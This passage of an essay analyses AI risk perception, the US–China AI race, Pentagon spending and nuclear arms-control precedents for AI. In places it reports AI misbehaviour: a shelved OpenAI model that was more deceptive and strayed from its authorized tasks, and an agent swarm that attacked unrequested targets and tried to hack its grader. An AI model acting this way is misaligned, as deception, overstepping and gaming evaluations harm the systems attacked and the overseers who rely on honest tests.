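The poll did not ask which risks people had in mind. Someone who worries about his job or his children's homework would count among the 57% even if he had never thought about loss of control. The message tests fit this reading, since messages about jobs and children moved people most and messages about extinction moved them least. So the public may be alarmed about AI and still overlook the gravest danger. AI's benefits are only one possible reason for this. People may also overlook the danger because it is abstract,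 has never happened, and sounds like science fiction.

Differences between age groups give some support to the argument that AI's benefits hide its risks. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were concerned, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. Young people probably use AI most, so the people who get the most from it probably worry least. The German survey also found that older people saw more risk and less benefit. But older people may simply be warier of new things.

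Voters also say they want restraint. AIPI found that they preferred required government review of the most capable models over voluntary review, 65% to 22%. In an April 2026 Change Research poll, a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar result from another poll.

Some of these polls come from groups that want rules on AI. AIPI campaigns for AI safety, and a coalition of artists and other creative workers paid for the poll that Jones reported. Wording also affects the answers. Support for banning local data centers fell from 57% to 38% when AIPI offered safety standards as an alternative. Finally, preferring safety in a survey requires no sacrifice from voters, whereas giving up a tool they use at work would.

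In other polls, respondents give more weight to the race. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of AI as a contest for dominance. Pew Research Center (2026) found less enthusiasm in June, when 43% of adults called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. More Republicans (54%) than Democrats (34%) said so.

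The polls can be reconciled, because a person can think American leadership is important and still put safety first when forced to choose. Many Americans told Pew Research Center they weren't sure which country was ahead, but those who named one chose China by three to one. If fear of falling behind were enough to make the public want a race, we would expect much stronger demand for one.

An agreement would also need China, where people seem to be more optimistic about AI. A 2019 study by Cui and Wu, which Brauner and colleagues describe, found that Chinese participants thought the benefits of several AI technologies outweighed the risks. Those who followed the media more saw more benefits, but not fewer risks. Brauner and colleagues think government-controlled media may be behind this. If so, the media promoted AI's benefits without making its risks less visible. People in some other countries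 are optimistic too. In a survey of more than 10,000 people in eight countries, published in 2021, Kelley and others found mostly worry in the United States, Canada and Australia, and more excitement in India, Brazil and Nigeria.

### People with a stake

Even if the public sees the risks, the people who build AI may not. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared the answers of 119 academics who work on AI with those of the 1,100 Germans on the same 71 statements.

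| Average rating (−100 to +100) | AI academics | German public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood within ten years | 25 | 13 |
| Risk | 19 | 35 |
| Benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Overall value | −4 | −20 |

The academics saw more benefit and less risk in AI than the public did, which fits the bright-side argument about people close to the technology. They also gave risk less weight in their overall judgments of AI, where benefit counted about three times as much as risk, compared with about twice as much for the public.

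But the academics' ratings of risk and benefit were less strongly correlated (−0.30) than the public's (−0.64). If academics thought AI was safe because they liked it, the correlation should be at least as strong among them as among the public. It seems more likely that they can judge risk and benefit separately and simply mind the risk less. That is closer to Amodei's "glittering prize" than to Harris's account of attention.

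The comparison has weaknesses. The academics were younger, with a median age of about 37 against 51, and nearly four in five were men. Since older Germans saw more risk, age may account for part of the gap. Brauner and colleagues invited about 450 researchers and got usable answers from roughly a quarter of them, including eleven who claimed only basic knowledge of AI. People who like AI are also more likely to make a career of it, so their optimism may have come before their stake in it.

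The academics may also be right to worry less. The public was more inclined than they were to expect that AI would destroy humanity or escape human control, and its greater fear does not necessarily make its judgment more accurate. But about a decade ago, the AI experts whom Müller and Bostrom surveyed put the chance that superintelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three.

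A university researcher in Germany also has much less at stake in AI than an American executive with shares in his company. Executives' public statements are poor evidence of what they perceive, because someone selling AI has reason to sound confident. Harris told Sam Harris that he thought some of the most optimistic people were lying, and that some were building bunkers. If he is right about the bunkers, AI's benefits have not hidden its risks from the people building them.

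Hinton's change of mind is another useful case because he knew as much about the technology as anyone, yet for years gave little credence to worries about it. In the conversation transcribed by The Singju Post, Sam Harris recalled Hinton explaining that progress had suddenly come much faster than people expected. On that account, Hinton had overlooked the danger because he believed it was a long way off, and he did not have to change his opinion of AI's benefits to recognize it.

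## How companies and governments behave in the AI race

Companies and governments can easily make statements about AI's risks. Their spending, the models they hold back and the promises they drop are better evidence of how seriously they take those risks. This evidence also helps to settle whether the AI race is an arms race, because most definitions of an arms race depend on what rivals spend and why.

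### Who pays and who owns the results

The American government paid for the Manhattan Project and owned what it produced. The project cost less than $50 billion in today's money. Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon planned to spend $420 billion in a single year, enough to pay for more than eight such projects. Some of that money goes to warehouses and ordinary computing, but even half of the total would pay for four.

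Shareholders, lenders and customers supply this money and expect a return. The companies own the resulting models and rent them out, including to the governments that might regulate them. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic put its potential market at $30 trillion while preparing to sell shares to the public. That figure is a sales pitch, which the leaders of the Manhattan Project did not have to make. Quartz reported that Anthropic's head, Amodei, has called the money at stake a "trap".

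### How long a lead lasts

A lead among the top companies can last only weeks. On October 28, 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*). Three weeks later, it ranked a newer Google model third, behind one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*).

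Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are further behind. The Rundown AI reported in December 2026, in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, that Amazon's Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%. But Ergo cost a tenth as much, and many buyers will accept a lower score at that price.

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, supposed on the podcast 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that the gap between the leading American and Chinese developers was six to twelve months. The gap can be shorter. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival, R1, four months later.

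The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, use this case to argue that a leader who speeds up also speeds up its followers. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release proved that the approach worked, and competitors then shifted their effort to a goal they knew was achievable. Soviet physicists had similarly learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb was feasible.

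Arbel and Tokson describe other ways knowledge spreads. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Developers also train their models on answers from other developers' models, which is called distillation. Anthropic says three Chinese companies distilled its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

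Some leads do last. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where the leaders have stayed ahead for decades because followers need factories and practical skill as well as ideas. Scharre thinks the United States has this kind of advantage in compute, though not in algorithms.

### A race without a finish line

Arbel and Tokson also object to the word "race". In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House promises to win the AI race "just like we won the space race", but the space race ended with the Moon landing and AI competition has no such endpoint. One country could win for good, they argue, only by conquering its rival, wrecking its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation, and officials who have that in mind should say so.

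AI development has no finish line, and its secrets leak. These are good reasons not to treat it as a sprint or use the Manhattan Project as a model, since that project did have a finish, the first nuclear test in New Mexico in July 1945. But they are poor reasons to reject the term "arms race", because the nuclear arms race had no finish line either and its secrets also leaked.

Superintelligence is the obvious finish line, if the race has one. If an AI could improve itself, a small lead might grow until nobody could close it. Arbel and Tokson doubt that this would happen, because returns to research usually diminish and because chips, factories and electricity would still limit the leader. They wrote in May 2026, and by September Amodei was saying that AI had begun to speed up its own development across the industry. Faster progress doesn't refute them, since a follower whose systems also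 improve themselves would speed up too. But it makes the possibility they set aside, a lead that nobody can close, more pressing.

### Whether military spending meets the definition

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace defined an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more countries at once. The countries must be comparable in strength, and the growth must come from their rivalry rather than from domestic causes. He put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10% and may reach 20 or 25%.

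Scharre applied this test in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) and concluded that AI fails it. He cited a Bloomberg Government estimate that the Pentagon devoted about $5 billion, or 0.7% of its budget, to AI research and development in fiscal 2020. On 80,000 Hours he rounded this to "about 1%" and said, "That's not an arms race. That's not even a priority." Rodriguez, the interviewer, gives the 1% in a summary without mentioning Bloomberg, so readers may mistake a six-year-old outside estimate for Scharre's own current one.

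The figure also doesn't quite address Wallace's question of how fast total military spending grows, because it measures only AI's share of that spending. The share could be small and still be growing very fast.

Scharre thinks armed forces are competing over adoption, or how well they use a technology that both sides can get. He estimates that the American military is at least five years behind the best commercial AI, and perhaps ten, so a company's lead of a few months makes no difference to it. The outcome depends on whether officers work out what to do with the tools, as they once had to with tanks and aircraft.

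He still sees danger in the competition. If one side lets machines decide faster than people can, the other may feel forced to do the same, even if the machines decide badly. He calls this an arms race in speed but prefers the term "security dilemma" for the wider situation, and neither requires a large budget.

### The buildup of 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, asked for far more. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $102.5 billion for new technology and autonomy, out of a total request of $1.45 trillion. The Senate Appropriations Committee has proposed less. Its bill, described in *Defense, 2027*, contains $6.2 billion for drones and defenses against them.

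| Spending | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and development, fiscal 2020 | $5 billion | 0.7% |
| New technology and autonomy, requested for 2027 | $102.5 billion | 7.1% |
| Drones and counter-drone systems, within that request | $53.6 billion | 3.7% |
| AI data centers and computing, within that request | $46 billion | 3.2% |
| Drones and counter-drone systems, Senate bill for 2027 | $6.2 billion | 0.6% |

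These categories don't match exactly, because many drones have a human pilot and AI inside other weapons isn't counted. MeriTalk also describes the $46 billion as paying for a multi-year effort, so the amount for any one year is smaller. Even so, the $46 billion is close to the cost of the whole Manhattan Project.

All of the $102.5 billion depended on a separate $350 billion package that Congress would have to pass. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said in November that a package of that size was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Scharre had said that the Pentagon's real first priority was the Joint Strike Fighter, a crewed jet. The Senate bill supports his claim, with $11.1 billion to buy, modify and maintain those jets, nearly twice its funding for drones.

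Whether the United States passes Wallace's test depends on the same package. Janes quotes a Pentagon official who described the full request as a 42% increase, which is an arms-race rate. Without the $350 billion, the increase falls below 10% before inflation. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* calls its total the largest annual sum in American history, adjusted for inflation, but puts it at 3.22% of national income, below the Cold War average.

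Rivalry with China explains only part of the growth. The committee also names Russia, Iran and North Korea, and Rogers wanted any smaller package to cover the budget shortfall left by operations in Venezuela and Iran. The test also requires a rival whose spending is growing just as abnormally. China announced a 7.2% increase for 2025, which is above the normal range but too small to count as an arms race, though many analysts think its published budget omits a lot of spending.

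The best evidence for an arms race is the Pentagon's proposed spending on autonomous warfare. The Pentagon set up a group for this purpose in late 2025 with $225 million, and The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare* reports that the request for 2027 was $54.6 billion, more than 240 times as much. The Senate bill gives the group an additional $3 billion, which is still thirteen times its first budget. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is still seeking the larger sum. In October he asked for roughly $50 billion to increase the stock of autonomous weapons from thousands to millions, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*.

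The AI race as a whole is not an arms race by Wallace's definition, because most of the money is private and isn't spent on weapons. Competition over autonomous weapons could become one soon, if Congress funds them and China responds by funding its own. Most of the scholars in Hatz's review take a similar view, accepting the term "arms race" only for military AI.

### Nuclear language in Washington

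Officials have talked as if the race were much further along than the budgets suggest. For example, the U.S.-China commission and Energy Secretary Chris Wright have both referred to a new Manhattan Project.

Officials have borrowed the Manhattan Project's wartime urgency, but their policy looks little like the original. The project put scientists, factories and secrets under an army general, whereas Trump's government has mostly tried to leave AI companies alone. Arbel and Tokson recount that Trump, on returning to office, canceled President Biden's order requiring AI companies to report on safety, and that the Action Plan then promised to cut "red tape". In September 2026 the White House announced an order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president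 praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Even within the military, funding has not always matched the rhetoric. Two directives in June 2026 required the national security agencies to adopt AI faster, but a request for $87.6 billion in emergency funds later that month included no dedicated money for AI software. Lackey (2026) makes this complaint in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* and acknowledges that his company sells such software to the Pentagon.

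The reasons officials give for racing are a partial test of the argument that AI's benefits hide its risks. Some reasons are about benefits: the Action Plan says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will "reap broad economic and military benefits". Others are about fear, as when Vice President Vance warned that Americans who paused might end up "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. Hegseth acknowledged the danger of moving fast but said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

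Hegseth is already aware of that risk, so he would learn nothing new from a warning that AI is dangerous. He may have weighed the risk badly, though, since a country might later regain a military advantage it lost by moving slowly, while an alignment failure might be permanent.

### One ability with two uses

Software security is the clearest case of one ability producing both the benefit and the danger. Attackers get into computers by finding mistakes in the code. Scharre compares the defender to someone guarding a castle with miles of walls, who has to watch every door because an attacker needs only one unlocked.

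An AI model that finds flaws in software could help defenders more than attackers. Defenders struggle to check all their code by hand, and once they find a flaw, most of the work of fixing it is done. As AI writes more of the world's software, there may also be fewer flaws to find. But many break-ins already exploit flaws that have a fix the victim hasn't installed, and a better way to find flaws wouldn't prevent those.

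Attackers also worry less about their tools misbehaving. A company may hesitate to run an AI system on its own network because the system might lock out employees as a security risk, but a criminal attacking someone else's network has no such worry. Scharre has heard good analysts argue both sides and does not claim to know whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

The risk here is easy to see, unlike in the usual account, where a benefit hides the danger. A security manager who buys a model that finds flaws in software knows what an enemy could do with it. But its defensive and offensive uses can't be separated, much as reactors that generate electricity also make plutonium. A developer that withholds the model leaves flaws open that someone else may find, but releasing it also helps attackers who would never have found them on their own.

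Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit the model's hacking skills. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal reversed less than a fifth of the increase that general progress had produced in one generation.

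### When companies held back

Moonshot still deserves some credit, because it gave up performance that customers could measure. OpenAI gave up its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in September 2026 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

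In the newest case, OpenAI and Anthropic used their models to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages, and told the American government. The New York Times reported in early December that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*. In their December 5 *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards, but they did not announce a pause.

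| Company | Danger it knew about | What it held back | What went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Deception and straying from authorized tasks | GPT-6.1 Astra | A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November |
| Moonshot, October 2026 | Use in cyberattacks | Training material on cyberattacks | Release of the model for anyone to download |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, December 2026 | New ways to break encryption | Access to the findings | Research, with no pause announced |

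These cases count against any strong claim that AI's benefits keep developers from seeing its risks. Each company knew of a specific danger and acted on it while rivals were close behind. But each company limited what it released and kept developing, and gave up only a few weeks, a few points on a test or the publication of some results.

OpenAI's decision may also have been commercial. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and a company that cared only about money might have shelved it too. The cryptography case is harder to explain that way, since a result that threatened encryption worldwide would have been excellent publicity, but the companies could still have feared lawsuits or government action.

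### When competition won

Companies' promises about the future have been less reliable. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out its safety rules, to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached conditions, such as announcing the change publicly.

In 2023, Anthropic promised not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it made little sense for one company to bind itself while competitors pressed ahead.

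Both companies gave rivals as the reason, and neither said that AI's benefits outweighed the danger. If their explanations are true, they acted out of fear of losing, which also drove Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb. In the formal models, this fear is separate from the size of the prize.

There is no good reason to take companies entirely at their word when they say their competitors would do it anyway, since that sounds more respectable than saying they want the revenue. Arbel and Tokson suspect that talk of a race gives companies a convenient excuse for neglecting safety. The motive could be fear, money, ambition or a sincere belief that the world is safer with this company in front, but an observer sees only the decision and the public explanation, which would be the same in each case.

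It is also impossible to observe how the same company would behave without rivals, but a case Scharre describes suggests that some of the haste would remain. No foreign country was racing to build the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, but its managers still cut corners. It crashed four times during development, killing 30 American service members. Under schedule pressure, the program had carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of one dangerous airflow effect, which then caused a crash that killed 19. The program's manager blamed a funding deadline.

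Such cases don't rule out the influence of rivals. Kaplan's explanation at least fits the timing, since Anthropic made its promise when it had fewer close competitors and dropped it when it had more. But Anthropic also had far more revenue to lose by 2026, so the timing alone can't separate the effect of competition from the effect of revenue.

### Amodei's call to slow down

Seven months after Anthropic dropped its promise, its head asked the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) begins with AI's benefits. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. The benefits are vivid to him, yet he still sees AI's risks, which suggests that vivid benefits alone are not enough to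 hide them.

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. One is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, because it increasingly helps build its own successors. The other is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

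He proposes that each leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Democratic governments would then seek an arrangement with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models throughout. Of these steps, Anthropic has committed only to giving evaluators access. He rejects the pause that others proposed in 2023 because, he argues, the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment.

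Critics have mostly pointed to Amodei's own interests. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, says that slowing the frontier sounds like statesmanship but protects a leading company from competitors. He also reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind agreed with Amodei within hours. This seems to count against his theory, because companies that are trying to overtake Anthropic should object to a rule that keeps them behind it. However, they might all gain at the expense of newcomers, and they gave up nothing by agreeing, since Amodei concedes that some of the coordination he wants would need the government's help to be legal.

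Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but not worried enough to delay selling shares. His best point is about the outside evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who sit inside banks. Those supervisors have the government's power behind them. Karpf argues that evaluators who earn a fraction of what the engineers beside them earn will sooner or later apply for jobs at the company. He expects them to behave more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

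Karpf goes too far in saying that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, because Amodei asks governments in the essay to require evaluators at other leading companies. Until a government requires them, though, Anthropic can dismiss its own evaluators at any time.

Downes (2026), in a commentary that shares the essay's title, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, doubts that the measures match the danger. He also quotes Anthropic's earlier statement that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. Anthropic dropped its promise for this reason, which is sound as long as no one else would pause too. It also means the slowdown depends on people Amodei doesn't control.

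The most serious difficulty is that democracies' lead over China may be too short for them to slow down enough on their own. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by the length of that lead. Amodei also writes that "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk. If the lead is six to twelve months, as Scharre supposed, democracies acting alone could gain six months to a year at most. The rest would have to come from an agreement with China.

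Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks what a lead would consist of. One country might have the better model while the other has more robots, factories or electricity. He also finds Amodei's essay inconsistent, since it warns that AI may escape human control and then assumes that a Chinese AI would obey the Chinese state. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Amodei presents the two as separate possibilities, either of which would be bad. His stronger objection, which Katzke and Futerman share, is that an overwhelming American lead might tempt Beijing to act first, for example against Taiwan.

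Anthropic went public on November 19, two months after the essay. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) reported that the offering raised about $81 billion and the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of its first day of trading. Investors who paid that price expect fast growth, which gives Anthropic a strong reason to keep any slowdown short.

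The sale is also hard for the cynics to explain, because a company about to sell shares doesn't usually announce that products like its own could soon cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Investors may have heard the warning as a boast about the technology's power, and Amodei may have expected them to.

Anthropic's founders and a trust keep almost all of the control of the company, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026), so other shareholders can't order it to speed up. The founders are free to accept a slower pace and a lower share price, but they have not yet had to choose between slowing down and protecting the share price.

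## Whether nuclear deterrence and arms control offer a model for AI

An AI slowdown that depends on people in other companies and countries needs some way to hold them to it. During the nuclear age, governments tried international ownership, inspections, treaties between rivals and the threat of destruction. People have since proposed an AI version of each.

### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman sent to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, told its members on June 14, 1946, that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He then presented a plan that Williams (2005) calls revolutionary.

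Much of it came from the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants had written for the State Department that March. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the consultants thought inspections alone would not be enough. They wanted an international authority to own all the raw materials for nuclear fuel, do all the work that had military uses, and supply countries with fuel for their power stations. The authority would spread its plants among many countries so that no single country would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed.

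Baruch made this plan stricter toward countries that violated it and more favorable to private industry. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with his own plan five days later.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and refineries | International authority | Private industry, under inspection or license | National governments |
| First step | Set up the authority | Survey raw materials, including Soviet ones | Ban atomic weapons |
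| When the United States gives up its bombs | After several stages | After several stages | Within three months |
| Response to cheating | Openness and cooperation, with no immediate punishment | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", with no veto | Each country's own laws, with the veto kept |

The entry on the Acheson-Lilienthal report's response to cheating follows an account by Los Alamos National Laboratory.

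The order of the steps made Baruch's plan look like a trap. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its scientific progress and its uranium supply, both unknown to the Americans. Under the plan, it would have had to show both at the start, while the United States went on making bombs. Gromyko's plan favored the Soviet Union just as heavily. That December, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

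Zaidi and Dafoe think that better diplomacy would not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin was committed to building a Soviet bomb, and inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed targets for American bombers. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years and worried little about a race. Baruch focused on abolishing the veto over punishments, although Wallace and others pointed out that a veto could not stop countries from acting against a country that cheated, by war if necessary.

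The hoped-for benefits of atomic energy complicated the plan. Its designers ruled out a simple ban because it would have meant giving up cheap electricity and new medicines, so they had to design an authority that could run an industry. But the United States and the Soviet Union fell out over bombs, secrets and the order of the steps, and probably would have done so even if uranium had been useful only for weapons.

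This history offers some encouragement to anyone who wants bold rules for AI. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that after Hiroshima, a proposal for international control that would normally have seemed naive became the official policy of the United States, the only country with the bomb. But support for it was thin. Baruch and his team favored it only if the United States did not have to compromise substantially, and they gave up on it when the Soviet Union refused their terms.

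In a RAND study that Hatz summarizes, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals cannot be expected to see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. They think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability in AI would mean. If they are right, and the United States proposed freezing frontier AI while American companies were ahead, China would see the proposal much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

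Some scholars covered in Hatz's review have revived the idea of international control, for instance through an international monopoly on compute. Private ownership is a serious obstacle. Truman offered bombs and plants that his government owned, whereas a president who offered frontier AI to an international body would first have to take it from the companies that own it. A monopoly on compute alone would leave companies their models and customers, but it would take the assets they have spent the most on.

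### Restraint in return for benefits

In the 1960s the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, thought eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. Neither superpower wanted this, and in 1965 they began serious negotiations on what became the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, they gained access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to work toward disarmament.

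The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries keep the first promise. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the agency inspects facilities and reports violations to the UN Security Council. Thirteen of the 35 seats on the agency's board go to countries chosen for their nuclear capability. The agency cannot punish anyone itself, and each of the five nuclear powers recognized by the treaty can veto Security Council action.

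Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains how the inspections work. Each country declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors measure the material, compare it with the country's accounts and keep the plants under surveillance. This works well at declared plants, so a government that wants a bomb builds a secret plant. Iraq nearly got a bomb this way. Governments responded in the 1990s with the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that lets inspectors visit a much wider range of sites, many at 24 hours' notice.

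| Agreements | Main method | Record, according to Baker |
|---|---|---|
| Basic inspection agreements | Checks on declared material | No attempt to divert a bomb's worth from inspected plants, but inspectors missed secret plants in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria |
| The same, with the Additional Protocol | Visits to many other sites as well | Inspectors found undeclared work in Iran |
| Three American-Russian missile treaties | Exchanged data, satellites and visits | One allegation of serious secret cheating, by Russia |
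| Nuclear test bans | A worldwide network of 300 sensors | The network detected all six North Korean tests |

Seven countries pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the treaty, and none acquired them as a member. North Korea announced its withdrawal several years before it had a bomb. Of McNamara's eight countries, only China, India, Israel and South Africa built one, and South Africa later dismantled its weapons. This is a better record than people expected in the 1960s, though alliances and the cost of a bomb partly explain it. The stronger inspections have rarely been tested. Baker knows of only one country, Iran, that pursued a weapon with the Additional Protocol in force.

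The treaty used the bright side of nuclear technology to buy restraint, the reverse of what the bright-side argument predicts. A simple calculation shows how this can work. Suppose that a country gains *G* if it cheats and gets away with it, loses *C* if inspectors catch it, and faces a probability *d* of getting caught. Keeping the agreement pays if

*d* > *G* / (*G* + *C*).

Inspectors need to catch more than half of all cheats if the gain equals the loss, and more than three-quarters if the gain is three times the loss. A shared benefit can raise *C*, because a country that depends on it loses more if its suppliers cut it off. It may also lower *G*, since a country that already has the best medicines gains less from developing them in secret. A benefit that only the cheat would enjoy, such as a decisive military lead, raises *G*. The same distinction, between shared cures and private profits,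 mattered in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Two proposals in Hatz's review apply the bargain to AI. Under Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after Atoms for Peace, member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and work together to keep essential inputs from countries that don't join. Emery-Xu and colleagues' "NPT+" would let advanced AI spread to a limited extent, regulate its use and give other countries a share of the benefits.

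Reactors were a dangerous reward because they made plutonium, as India's 1974 test showed. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that sharing a dual-use technology under international rules spreads it to countries determined to make weapons, and they expect the same of AI. But AI's benefits may be safer to share than a reactor was, because a supplier can let another country use a model that runs on the supplier's own computers and can cut off access later. Canada, which supplied India's reactor, had no way to take back the plutonium. A supplier that handed over chips or the model itself would have the same problem.

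The reward also has to be something that countries can't easily get elsewhere. Anyone can download a model that is some months behind the best, so members would have to offer more, perhaps compute or early access to new drugs. That could attract the many countries that have no hope of building frontier AI themselves, but it would do little to restrain China, which can build it. The nuclear bargain had the same limit, since the superpowers did not give up their weapons in exchange for reactors and needed separate treaties with each other.

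The American government has so far treated AI's benefits as a reason to avoid rules. Vice President Vance said at a Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, as Dodge and Hochberg recount. A president who wanted an agreement could offer other countries a share in those benefits if they accepted inspections.

### Chips instead of uranium

AI Frontiers reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called for an international institution to govern AI. Its inspectors would need something to count, and chips are the obvious choice. Like uranium, chips are physical, and a developer needs a lot of them.

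Chips differ from uranium in two ways that matter to an inspector. They give off no radiation, so a hidden stock is harder to detect, and once a developer has used them to train a model, anyone who obtains the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can copy it. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who favor controls on compute, acknowledge both problems. They borrow the nuclear idea of controlling a scarce input without claiming that chips behave like uranium.

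Even when inspectors find a chip, they learn little about how it is used. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* contrasts this with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. That treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so experts built a detector that distinguished the two missiles by the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument can show whether an AI model will be harmful. Researchers are studying what happens inside models, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

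In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Inspectors at a nuclear power station learn almost nothing about a country's tanks or its financial system. To check an AI model, they say, inspectors would probably need its algorithms and training data. That access could expose military weaknesses and commercial secrets throughout the economy, in which case governments would rather race than allow inspections.

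If Vaynman and Volpe are right, AI's usefulness makes restraint harder even when it doesn't hide the dangers. Two governments could both fear superintelligence and still be unable to let each other's inspectors in, because the same technology runs their factories and armies.

Baker's answer is to inspect the chips and leave the models alone. He considers only one activity, training on thousands of specialized chips, and goes through the main obstacles to checking it:

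- **Secrecy.** Countries would have to disclose where their data centers are. Nearly all countries have told inspectors where their nuclear plants are, and the superpowers even told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. A mechanism built into the chips could show whether a training run followed the rules without revealing the code or data.
- **Cost.** Inspectors would visit data centers to check that the chips were there and that nobody had tampered with them. Baker's rough calculations put the direct cost of these visits at or below that of nuclear inspections.
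- **Lack of precedent.** Governments could start with a weak system and strengthen it later. Nuclear inspectors began with research reactors, and the superpowers allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they allowed them for long-range ones.

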